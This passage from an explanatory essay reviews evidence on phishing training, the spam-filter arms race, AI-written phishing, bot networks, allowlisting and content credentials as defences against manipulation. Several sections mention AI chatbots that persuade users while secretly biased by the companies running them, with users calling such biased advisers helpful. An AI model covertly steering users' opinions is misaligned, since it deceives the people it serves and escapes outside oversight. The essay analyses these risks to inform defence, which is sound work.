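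The groups that received lessons clicked less often than the control group, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but no kind of lesson was reliably the best. The organisation's compulsory annual security course seemed to do even less. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

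The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on the notice about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference with the vacation email, which fooled 31% of the control group and between 30% and 32% of each trained group. It helped more with a weak lure about a login problem, which fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1% of each trained group.

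Two of the researchers told a security conference, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" (Dameff and Mirian, 2025, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*). A manager who wanted to report progress could send test emails that were easier to spot.

About 10% of employees clicked a simulated phishing link in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people passed seven tests and failed the last. Embedded training teaches only people who have already clicked, so it misses many of those who will click next.

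The people who did get lessons spent ten seconds or less on over half of them and completed only 24%. They were no less likely to complete a repeat lesson than their first, so boredom with repetition doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate. By contrast, volunteers in one of the earlier laboratory studies that favoured training spent 15 minutes on the material.

People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. But people chose whether to finish, and those who answer every question may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that finishing a page of tips brought no such benefit, so carefulness can't be the whole explanation. This is only partly convincing. People finished the general interactive lesson half as often as the general page of tips, so those who finished the lesson may have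 been unusually patient.

### Lessons and reminders

An earlier trial suggested that lessons could do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight fake emails over 15 months. Half were sent to a lesson page when they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half did something dangerous 2,730 times in all (about 4.6% of the emails), compared with 2,155 times (about 3.7%) in the half without lessons.

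A later survey may help explain the increase. Among respondents who remembered the lesson page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey, but the increase was found in a large randomised comparison.

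Warnings worked much better in the same trial. A short notice above the fake email, saying that it looked suspicious, cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427. A longer notice listing the reasons did hardly any better. Real-world warnings may work less well, because the company put these notices only on its fake emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up at a Swiss company, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, to test whether people benefit from a lesson's content or just from the reminder that phishing exists. They sent 4,554 employees three fake emails in six weeks. Some employees who entered their details on a fake website got a lesson. Others got only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and a control group heard nothing.

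Among people who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group failed all three, compared with 1.5% of those who got only the company's warning and 0.7% of those who got the lesson. The lesson seems to have added little to the warning. These percentages represent only ten people, two people and one person, but interviews with 25 employees supported the same conclusion. Almost none of those who had seen the lesson page had read it, and the few who did read it said they already knew the rules. They had clicked because they were rushing through a full inbox.

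Requiring people to take a lesson after they fell for a second simulated attack had no measurable benefit, and neither did promising them chocolate for reporting phishing. Lessons sent the next morning worked about as well as immediate ones, which suggests that the lessons served mainly as reminders.

The timing of the tests may help explain why the two trials disagree. The fake emails came about two months apart in the 15-month trial and about two weeks apart in the follow-up. People may be more alert for a few weeks after a mistake and then slip back, much as the effect of an inoculation video fades when people forget the video.

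### Why other studies disagree

Some studies report much larger benefits. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) spent 12 months following just over 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter, and the researchers credit the training.

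The training may have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The companies used 31 different emails, with success rates ranging from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix could have greatly altered the monthly figures. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. Staff turnover also affected the results, since new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of the failures. They may have lacked training or not yet known what a normal company email looked like.

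Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again. Chance could produce this result even if nobody learned anything. Suppose every employee takes ten tests and always has a 5.1% chance of failing each one, which was the average in the study. About 41% would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail exactly once.

Ho and colleagues point out that older field studies in which failures declined over time often had no true control group. Because one lure can fool 2% of people and another 30%, a decline may mean only that the later emails were easier to spot.

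Only people who click on a simulated phishing email get a lesson, so the people who get lessons are more prone to clicking than the colleagues who don't. Comparing the two groups will therefore make the training look useless or harmful even if it helps.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to correct for this with records of 192,840 fake emails sent to 19,341 employees of a large research university over 17 campaigns. People clicked on the next email 20% of the time after clicking on one, compared with 9% after not clicking. Some people may always be more likely to click, or clicking and then seeing a friendly lesson page may have taught them that clicking has no bad consequences.

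After adjusting for each person's history and for lasting differences between people, the researchers estimated that clicking and then being shown a lesson raised a person's chance of clicking in the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If the lower figure is right, lasting differences would explain more than 85% of the repeat clicking. The effect was larger when the next email used similar tactics. It almost disappeared when the lesson page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and also urged people to report suspicious emails.

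The campaign records are useful evidence about who clicks, but weaker evidence about the effect of the lessons. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page, so we can't tell from them what the same people would have done without one. Each campaign also had its own lesson page, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the page's design from the effect of the email that led to it.

A cleaner approach is to train a random group before the test, whether or not its members have ever clicked. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, did this with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some watched video lectures and took a quiz, some also did interactive exercises, and a control group got no training until after the study. The click rate was 10.6% for the lecture group, 10.4% for the group with added exercises and 9.8% for the control group,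 and the differences were not statistically significant. The difficulty of the lure again mattered more than training, with harder lures raising the click rate from 7% to 15%.

The control group had only 462 people, because the company needed nearly everyone to complete the training on time. That is too few to rule out a benefit of about two percentage points, so the result is compatible with UC San Diego's. There was also weak evidence that training helped against the hardest emails but made people click more on the easy ones.

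In an early poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis wrote that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, based on about 4,000 people. In the full sample, 9.9% of the people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The randomised trials have found ordinary training slightly helpful, slightly harmful or ineffective, but none of the large ones found a big average benefit. Better lessons might still work, particularly if people completed them.

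### When one click is enough

Even a real reduction of 1.7 percentage points does little for a company that an attacker can enter through any one employee. Suppose an attacker emails ten people, and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 65%

If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the result is

1 − (1 − 0.083)^10 ≈ 58%

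With 100 recipients, the chance that at least one clicks is above 99.9% either way. To bring that chance down to 5% with ten recipients, the company would have to cut the click rate to about 0.5%, well below the rate for even the least effective lure at UC San Diego.

The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because not every click leads to a break-in. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, at least a quarter of the clicks led to nothing dangerous. The small gain also matters more when each victim is harmed separately. If criminals steal from a bank's customers individually, cutting the number of victims from 100 to 83 spares 17 people. A company trying to keep attackers out of its network benefits much less from the same improvement.

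The San Diego researchers therefore advise organisations to invest in technical measures instead, such as logins that need more than a password (UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*).

### Employees as an alarm

The same arithmetic helps the defender when one report is enough to raise the alarm. If 100 people get a phishing email and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly will. The security team can then delete the email from everyone else's inbox and block the website it links to.

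Lain and colleagues tested this idea in their 15-month trial, for which the company added a "report phishing" button to its email program. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% arrived within half an hour. From these figures, they estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report the email, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. They had to estimate this because the company sent its fake emails at scattered times, while a real attacker might send them all at once.

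Employees also reported 918 real phishing emails in the last five months of the study. By searching for similar messages, the researchers linked these to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Reporting didn't decline over the 15 months, and employees reported more when the company told them they had been right.

Many of the reports were mistaken. Of 7,191 reported emails that were not tests, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Some 21,000 people at the company had the reporting button, but an automatic filter sorted most of the reported emails, so the security staff had to judge only about one and a half a day by hand. A false report takes little staff time in such a system, so the company can encourage employees to report anything that looks odd.

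A report of a phishing email still has to come before the first click. In Rozema and Davis's study, it did for nine of the 17 fake emails that drew both clicks and reports. For those nine, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, which is enough time only if the response is largely automatic. Training made no clear difference to whether the report or the click came first.

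Reporting works somewhat like a patch, because one employee who reports a suspicious message can protect thousands of colleagues who haven't learned to spot it. It works best when the attacker sends the same message to many people. AI can cheaply write a different message for each target, as Heiding and colleagues' phishing system did. A report may then help only the person who made it, unless the messages share a link or some other feature that a computer can search for.

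### From clicks to beliefs

These trials leave open the possibility that people can learn to resist persuasion. The employees in the Swiss interviews mostly knew how to recognise phishing and clicked because they were distracted. Someone who spends nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot is paying attention, and may have time to use what a lesson taught them. They are more likely to struggle because the chatbot makes more claims than they can check. Phishing lessons barely address that problem, since an employee can settle most doubts about an email by phoning the supposed sender.

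Training people to resist manipulation, like phishing training, probably works better on volunteers than on people who didn't ask for it. Phishing lessons looked effective in laboratories but much less so in workplaces, where most people closed the page. Nearly all the evidence for inoculation and media literacy comes from people researchers had recruited to watch, read or play. The YouTube campaign, which reached people who hadn't asked for a lesson, had a much smaller effect than the same videos had in experiments. Anyone planning to teach a whole population to resist manipulation should expect a similar drop.

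Click rates, like tests that use only false headlines, can't distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. An employee who never opens a link would pass every test in these trials but miss a good deal of real work.

The one-click calculation mostly doesn't apply to public opinion, because a political campaign has to persuade many people. A lesson that made everyone slightly harder to persuade would reduce the campaign's total effect roughly in proportion, so a reduction too small to protect a company's network could still matter in a close vote.

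Reporting is harder to transfer to AI persuasion. When an employee reports a suspicious email from the help desk, the security team can check whether the help desk sent it and has the authority to delete every copy. It is harder to check whether a political argument is manipulative, and few people would want an official to delete it for them. If the argument comes from a chatbot in a private conversation, there may also be no other recipient to warn.

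## How email defenders beat spam

When a security team deletes a reported email from every inbox, it does on a small scale what large email providers do all day. Spam, or unwanted bulk email, grew from about 10% of all mail in 1998 to as much as 80% in the mid-2000s, but only a small fraction of it reached people's inboxes. Providers mostly won a long arms race with spammers by changing what reached people, without making people harder to fool.

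### Scoring the words

The first filters used rules that people wrote by hand. The programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports in *A Plan for Spam* that looking for the word "click" caught about 80% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his genuine mail. But when he made his rules stricter to catch the rest, they blocked more and more genuine messages.

In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had proposed letting a computer learn the signs of spam from examples. Their *naive Bayes* filter starts with a pile of spam and a pile of genuine mail, and works out how common each word is in each pile. When a new message arrives, the filter multiplies the evidence from its words:

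odds of spam = P(spam)/P(genuine) × P(word 1 | spam)/P(word 1 | genuine) × P(word 2 | spam)/P(word 2 | genuine) × …

The first fraction is the ratio of spam to genuine messages in incoming mail. P(word 1 | spam) is the chance that a spam message contains the first word. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent, even though words such as "special" and "offer" often appear together. This assumption tends to make its probabilities too extreme.

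Suppose that spam and genuine mail are equally common, and that the filter judges a message by only four words. Based on Graham's mail, his filter rated "madam" and "promotion" as 99 times more likely to appear in spam than in genuine mail. It rated "sorry" as about 11 times, and "shortest" as about 20 times, more likely to appear in genuine mail. The odds that the message is spam are then 99 × 99 ÷ (11 × 20), or about 44 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Graham treated anything above 90% as spam, so his filter would catch this message.

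The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Sahami and colleagues blocked one only if its probability of being spam was above 99.9%. That makes sense if losing a genuine message is 999 times as bad as having to delete a junk one.

In one test, a filter trained on one person's mail from the previous year caught 36 of the 45 junk messages among the 222 that arrived the following week. It wrongly blocked three others: a piece of spam that somebody had forwarded and two news stories about hype in the search-engine business. The filter also used evidence other than words, such as whether a message came from a university address or arrived at night, when people sent most junk mail.

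### How spammers answered

Spammers started by disguising words typical of spam. They wrote "vi@gra", or put an invisible comment in the middle of "free" so that readers saw the whole word but the filter processed two fragments. Graham pointed out that misspelling works badly against a filter that keeps learning. Legitimate senders almost never write "vi@gra", so after a few examples the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

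Spammers kept track of what worked. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, replaced letters with numerical codes. Microsoft learned to detect this trick, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Breaking up words with comments and similar tricks was harder to detect, and the share of spam that did this rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

A cleverer method was to leave the sales pitch alone and add innocent words. In the four-word example, adding "describe", which appeared in none of Graham's 4,000 spam messages, divides the odds that the message is spam by 99. That probability falls to 31%, so the message gets through.

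In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well adding words to spam got it past filters trained on Hotmail messages. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through.

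A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only about 30 words to disguise spam. To find them, the spammer would alter a genuine message one word at a time until the filter blocked it, then look for words that got it unblocked. Those words would also help disguise real spam.

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining weakened these attacks, especially when the newest examples counted for more. Another countermeasure, described in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), is to treat common words as neutral and rely on words that an outsider could not guess. Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp, so the word "Lisp" worked almost like a password to his inbox. It would not have helped a spammer reach somebody who never discussed programming. Differences between personal filters therefore gave some of the same protection as differences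 between computers.

Spammers also moved their sales pitches into pictures and surrounded them with harmless text. Reading the words in every picture would have taken too much computing power, so defenders compared each picture with those in known spam. Spammers responded by altering each copy slightly or cutting the picture into pieces that the recipient's computer put back together. They now had to make every copy different as well as get past the word filter.

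### Judging the sender

Filters kept up with these changes because users supplied fresh examples. By the mid-2000s, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail, and Microsoft could train a new filter in about an hour. Microsoft needed this speed because spammers adapted to some new techniques within a week.

Attackers can also corrupt a filter that learns from incoming mail. Nelson showed in 2008 that someone who controlled 1% of a filter's training messages could make it unusable. The attacker fills spam with ordinary words, so the filter starts to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks genuine mail. One of the two defences Nelson tested greatly reduced the damage.

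Spammers can keep rewriting a message, but they still have to send it from somewhere, so defenders began sharing lists of internet addresses that had sent spam. Spammers got around these lists by renting other people's infected computers, in one case for $3 a month each. The lists often caught up quickly. In one spam network that researchers watched in 2008, 81% of the infected computers appeared on a single list. Computers that weren't on the list at first but were added later typically took an hour and a half to appear.

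A sender's good reputation is of little use to defenders if anyone can impersonate the sender, and email originally let people put any address they liked in the "From" line. Standards including SPF and DKIM now make this harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending computer adds a signature that the receiver can check using a published key.

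DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, explains in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that it also lets a domain's owner tell receivers how to treat mail that fails the checks and ask for reports about it. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced that DMARC had joined the IETF's formal standards track in May.

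Authentication identifies the domain a message came from, but doesn't show that its owner is honest. Spammers were early users of one authentication scheme, because they could register a new domain and authenticate their mail from it. But a new domain has no good record, and sending spam soon gives it a bad one. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how a provider gave authenticated domains reputation scores and used them to classify new mail.

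Since February 2024, Google has applied special rules to anyone who sends at least 5,000 emails a day to Gmail users, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. The requirements include all three authentication standards and one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail, according to Leave Me Alone, an email-unsubscribing service. Google also recommends keeping spam complaints below 0.1% and never reaching 0.3%, which is 15 complaints per 5,000 emails.

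### Why small leaks mattered to spammers

Filtering hurt spammers badly because they earned so little from each message. Graham estimated in 2002 that spam got at most 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 for a mail-order catalogue. Spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing.

In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed orders to the network and changed the links in its emails, so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. Over 26 days, the spammers sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails through these machines, and mail servers accepted about 83 million of them. The copied site had 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent.

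Those orders would have brought in $2,731.88, just under $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send the spam reportedly cost nearly $80 per million, so an advertiser who paid that price would have lost about nine-tenths of the money. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They estimated that the whole network might earn $3.5 million a year from it, though they warned against generalizing from a single campaign.

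A spammer's average profit per message is

s · q · v − c

where s is the share of messages that reach an inbox, q is the chance that a delivered message leads to a sale, v is the income from a sale and c is the cost of sending one message. If a filter improves from stopping 99% of spam to stopping 99.9%, s falls from 1% to 0.1%. The spammer's income falls by nine-tenths, while the cost stays the same. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let only about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Evading a filter can also reduce q, because a message without an exciting sales pitch attracts fewer buyers.

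Getting paid was another weak point for spammers. In 2011, another group of researchers reported buying goods from spam-advertised sites and tracing the payments. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases they could trace, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Spammers could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar, but setting up a new account for card payments took days or weeks. Cutting off those accounts could therefore hurt spammers more than taking down their websites.

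### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Graham hoped that good filters would eventually make spammers give up, but they haven't. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025. This is well below the 80% of the mid-2000s, although the two figures may not be directly comparable.

Most spam never reaches an inbox. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the percentage for phishing and malware. If Gmail stopped exactly 99.9% of spam, about 14 million spam messages would still get through every day, or about one every four months for each of its estimated 1.8 billion users.

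Many people probably feel they get more spam than this, partly because they count newsletters they no longer want. Google's percentage also depends on knowing which messages were spam, so it may leave out deceptive emails that nobody recognises.

Genuine messages blocked by mistake are also hard to count. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen write in *The War Against Spam* that users rarely feel a need to check their spam folders, and take this as evidence that Google's filter seldom blocks genuine mail. But Graham had warned that people stop checking when filters get very good, so they are less likely to notice a genuine message in the spam folder.

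Spammers and email defenders both now use AI. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that a language model trained on malicious email blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. A joint study by Columbia Engineering and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written at least 51% of spam by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, where a criminal poses as a colleague or business partner. Attackers mostly used AI to improve their writing and produce several versions of a message. The study looked only at malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show how much AI-written spam gets past filters.

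A laboratory test suggests that some filters would struggle to catch spam rewritten by AI. The free filter SpamAssassin let through as much as 73.7% of the spam that a language model had rewritten, compared with at most 0.4% when researchers only swapped words using a dictionary. The AI rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million, which is more than 200 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million. A spammer could save money by sending many copies of each rewritten message, but filters could then look for the copies. The cost would be less of an obstacle if AI became cheaper.

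Targeted attacks have very different economics. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. For some of them, AI searched the web for public information about the recipient and wrote a personal message for about 3 cents. On average, 10.0% of people clicked on these messages, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for emails that humans had personalised. The much smaller experiment by Heiding and colleagues had found that AI did as well as human experts. Czybik and colleagues used only models that an attacker could run privately and made little effort to optimise them, which may partly explain the difference.

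At these rates, each click on an AI-personalised email costs about 30 cents. Storm-era spam was far cheaper to send, but at $80 per million emails, each visit to the pharmacy site cost about $2.60. The comparison is rough because the experiments were 18 years apart and filters had already removed most of Storm's emails.

A filter also has less evidence for judging a personal message. The message may have no close copies, come from a hijacked account with a good reputation, and reach nobody else who could report it. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda estimate that targeted messages make up 0.1% of phishing emails. If so, a filter could stop 99.9% of phishing emails and still miss every targeted one.

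### Bot networks and private conversations

Email providers beat most spam under unusually favourable conditions. They could see all the mail sent to their users. Spammers had to send huge numbers of similar messages, and made so little from each that a better filter could make spamming unprofitable. Users could usually recognise spam at a glance and report it quickly. If a filter caught a genuine message by mistake, the message normally went to a folder where the recipient could find it.

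A large bot network meets some of these conditions. Suppose someone runs 10,000 fake social media accounts that use AI to argue for the same policy. A platform can see everything its accounts post, although an operator who spreads the accounts across several platforms can hide part of the campaign from each. AI can word every post differently, but the accounts still have to promote the same policy, and they may share internet addresses or become active at the same times.

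Google already uses similar evidence to find fraudulent advertisers. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* reports that the company examines signals such as account age, behaviour and campaign patterns. Google closed more than 24.9 million advertising accounts in 2025.

User reports would be less reliable against political bots than against spam. People can easily recognise an unwanted advert for pills, but they may not be able to tell a bot from a real person whose opinions irritate them. Some would also report posts just because they disagreed with them, which could corrupt the filter much as Nelson's attack did.

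A government trying to influence an election doesn't need its bots to make money, so making them unprofitable may not stop it. Filtering would still reduce how many people it could reach on a given budget. Filtering mistakes would do more harm than they do in email, because removing a real person's political posts could silence them just before a vote. The platform can limit this harm by looking for fake accounts instead of judging opinions, though if fake accounts are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will flag many real people. Spam defences should therefore work reasonably well against large bot networks on a platform whose owner wants to stop them.

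Spam defenses are much less suited to one long private conversation in which a chatbot changes someone's mind. The company running the chatbot can see the conversation, but may itself be responsible for the persuasion. If an attacker runs the model, no independent defender may be able to see the conversation. The chatbot also doesn't need to repeat itself, since it can answer each person's particular doubts.

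The person may not know there is anything to report, like the people who called their secretly biased AI advisers helpful. The economics also favour the persuader. Storm sent over 12 million emails for each attempted sale, whereas a single conversation with a persuasive chatbot can noticeably shift a person's opinion. A filter would have to tell manipulation from good argument, and a mistake could withhold accurate information that the person had asked for.

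Unlike a user, a chatbot company can compare many conversations. If its model produces arguments against a policy in 100,000 conversations and for it in almost none, the company may spot a bias it didn't know about, even if each conversation looks reasonable by itself. But a company that had introduced the bias deliberately would have little reason to report it. Outside researchers usually can't read users' private conversations, so they would have to look for the bias by running their own test conversations.

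## Detection, allowlists and sandboxes for what people read

An email filter delivers every message unless there is good reason to block it. Security engineers call this policy *default permit*. The opposite policy, *default deny*, blocks everything except what is on an *allowlist* of approved items. Default deny can stop an attack that nobody recognises, so it might protect people from manipulation that no filter can detect. Its main drawback is that it also blocks harmless material that nobody has approved.

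Microsoft's old web server used default permit, since it accepted any address in which it found no forbidden characters. Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, describes the alternative in a 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. At Ranum's urging, a client with a banking website listed every correctly formed address and diverted all other requests to a separate, locked-down machine. That rule would have stopped the oddly encoded address even if nobody had heard of the trick.

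Ranum calls the usual approach of listing known threats "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts thought 200 to 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. A list of those 30 programs is much easier to maintain, and it also blocks viruses that nobody has discovered yet.

### Why no detector can be perfect

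In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. Suppose a detector were always right. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects other programs if the detector labels it harmless, and infects nothing if the detector labels it a virus. The detector would be wrong in either case.

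Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we take any program, prevent it from infecting anything, and add a virus that starts only when the program finishes. The combination behaves like a virus only if the original program stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore be used to tell whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

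Evans warns against making too much of this, because a detector that sometimes errs can still be very useful. Cohen similarly observed that although no detector catches every virus, any given virus can be caught by some detector.

The proof doesn't apply directly to persuasion, because a message can't run a detector on itself and nobody has a formal definition of manipulation. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can get much the same result by testing drafts and sending only those that pass. Viruses are also hard to define. Cohen's definition includes some legitimate programs, such as a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that produces a new version of itself. Manipulation is even harder to define, because the same burglar alarm advert can inform one viewer and exploit another.

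### How false alarms swamp a good detector

Even a very accurate detector will be wrong most of the time if manipulation is rare. If *p* is the share of messages that are manipulative, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest messages that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector flags 99% of manipulative messages and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 99 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged messages (99 of 1,098) would be manipulative. A platform that deleted every flagged message would remove about ten honest messages for each manipulative one.

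Catching the one manipulative message the detector still misses would barely change the share of its alarms that are correct. Cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. If 45% of messages were manipulative, about 99% of alarms would be correct. Spam makes up roughly that proportion of email, which is one reason spam filters work.

A platform can take advantage of this by focusing on places where manipulation is common. If one in ten messages from newly created accounts is manipulative, 92% of the alarms about those accounts will be right. Similarly, allowlisting software can put unfamiliar programs on a "graylist" until someone has checked them, instead of accepting or refusing them immediately.

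### What allowlisting costs on computers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, considers allowlisting programs one of the most effective ways to secure a computer. Its *Implementing application control* (2011, updated 2023) recommends that organisations check the rules at least once a year and log what the computer blocks, since a blocked program may be the first sign of an attack.

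In their *Guide to Application Whitelisting* for the US standards agency NIST, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) warn that an organisation needs trained staff to maintain the allowlist. If the staff fall behind, the computer may block legitimate programs, including updates that fix security flaws. Allowlisting works best on centrally managed machines that always run the same programs. Sedgewick and colleagues consider it generally impractical on home computers, which are not centrally managed.

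The organisation also has to decide what to put on the list. It can approve one exact file by its cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This is very precise, but every update needs a new entry. It can instead approve everything from a particular publisher, which takes much less work but admits all of that publisher's software, including old versions with known flaws. Approving files by name alone is nearly useless, because an attacker can give a malicious file any name.

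Attackers also misuse approved programs. Most allowlists admit the tools that Microsoft supplies with Windows, and intruders can use some of those tools in their attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends using Microsoft's blocklist of risky programs alongside the allowlist, and its *Application control* requires the blocklist at the upper two of its three security levels. So even a strict default-deny system needs some of the "enumerating badness" that Ranum ridiculed.

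### Approving sources instead of statements

An allowlist of programs stays useful because someone who uses 30 programs today will probably want most of the same ones next month. But people read the news to learn things they don't know, so nobody can approve the statements in advance. An allowlist for information has to approve sources instead, much as a company approves a software publisher, and it then lets through those sources' mistakes as well.

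Many people already use allowlists when they answer calls only from numbers they know or get their news from a few chosen outlets. This stops most approaches by strangers, but known contacts pass on things from elsewhere. Cohen's first experimental virus spread this way, hidden in a new program that he announced on the computer system's bulletin board. In five trials the virus gave him full control of the system in under 30 minutes on average, and it infected even people who knew about the experiment.

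One remedy Cohen discusses is to count how many times a piece of information has been passed on and block it beyond a set limit. With a limit of one, a user can accept a trusted colleague's own work without worrying about whom the colleague trusts. Similarly, a reader could believe a friend's account of what she saw but not a post she forwarded. The news services that repeated the Emulex hoax trusted Internet Wire, which had trusted a forged email. If they had refused second-hand reports, they would have called Emulex.

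Few people can list every source worth reading, so teachers have developed habits for judging unfamiliar ones. In 2017 the education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students judged websites. The fact-checkers soon left an unfamiliar site to find out what others said about it, which is called lateral reading. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a professional design or an official-looking name often misled them. Someone who reads laterally in effect graylists a new source until they have checked it.

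Checking everything would take too long, so Anastasia Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues also recommend "critical ignoring". They advise people to remove distracting apps, leave trolls unanswered, and decide what deserves attention before evaluating it. Now that AI text is so easy to produce, this approach is more suitable than careful reading. But people who ignore most of what they see will miss things they would have wanted to know.

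### Signed photographs and video

A list of trusted sources is of little use if an attacker can impersonate them. Arup's employee seemed to be talking to colleagues, who would have been on any list of known contacts. For photographs, video and sound, the best-known remedy is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file, and signs it together with a fingerprint of the file. A reader's software can then check whether anyone has altered the file since, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

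C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a programme that assesses products that sign files, products that check signatures, and authorities that issue certificates. C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. C2PA (2025) promises to add any certificate authority that meets its requirements to the trust list. In January 2026 C2PA froze an older, interim list, but files signed with a certificate from that list while it was valid will still count as valid under the old rules.

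Adoption of content credentials is growing but patchy. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that Sony has released a professional video camera that signs its footage, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026). But *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, from the software company SoftwareSeni, notes that platforms may strip the credentials when somebody uploads a file. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticises Samsung for adding credentials on its Galaxy S25 phones only to photos edited with AI. An allowlist needs ordinary photos to carry a signature, which Samsung's approach does not provide.

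In NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain stress that these credentials need to be widely adopted. Wide adoption makes a missing signature more informative. Suppose 5% of the photographs that people see are fakes, and none of the fakes carries a camera's signature. If cameras sign 10% of genuine photographs, 5.5% of unsigned photographs are fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If cameras sign 95% of genuine photographs, 51% of unsigned photographs are fake, and readers have good reason to be suspicious of them.

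A camera will sign footage of a staged scene, so footage with a valid signature can still be misleading. Signatures would also do little against persuasive chatbots, because users generally already know they are talking to an AI.

### What a closed list shuts out

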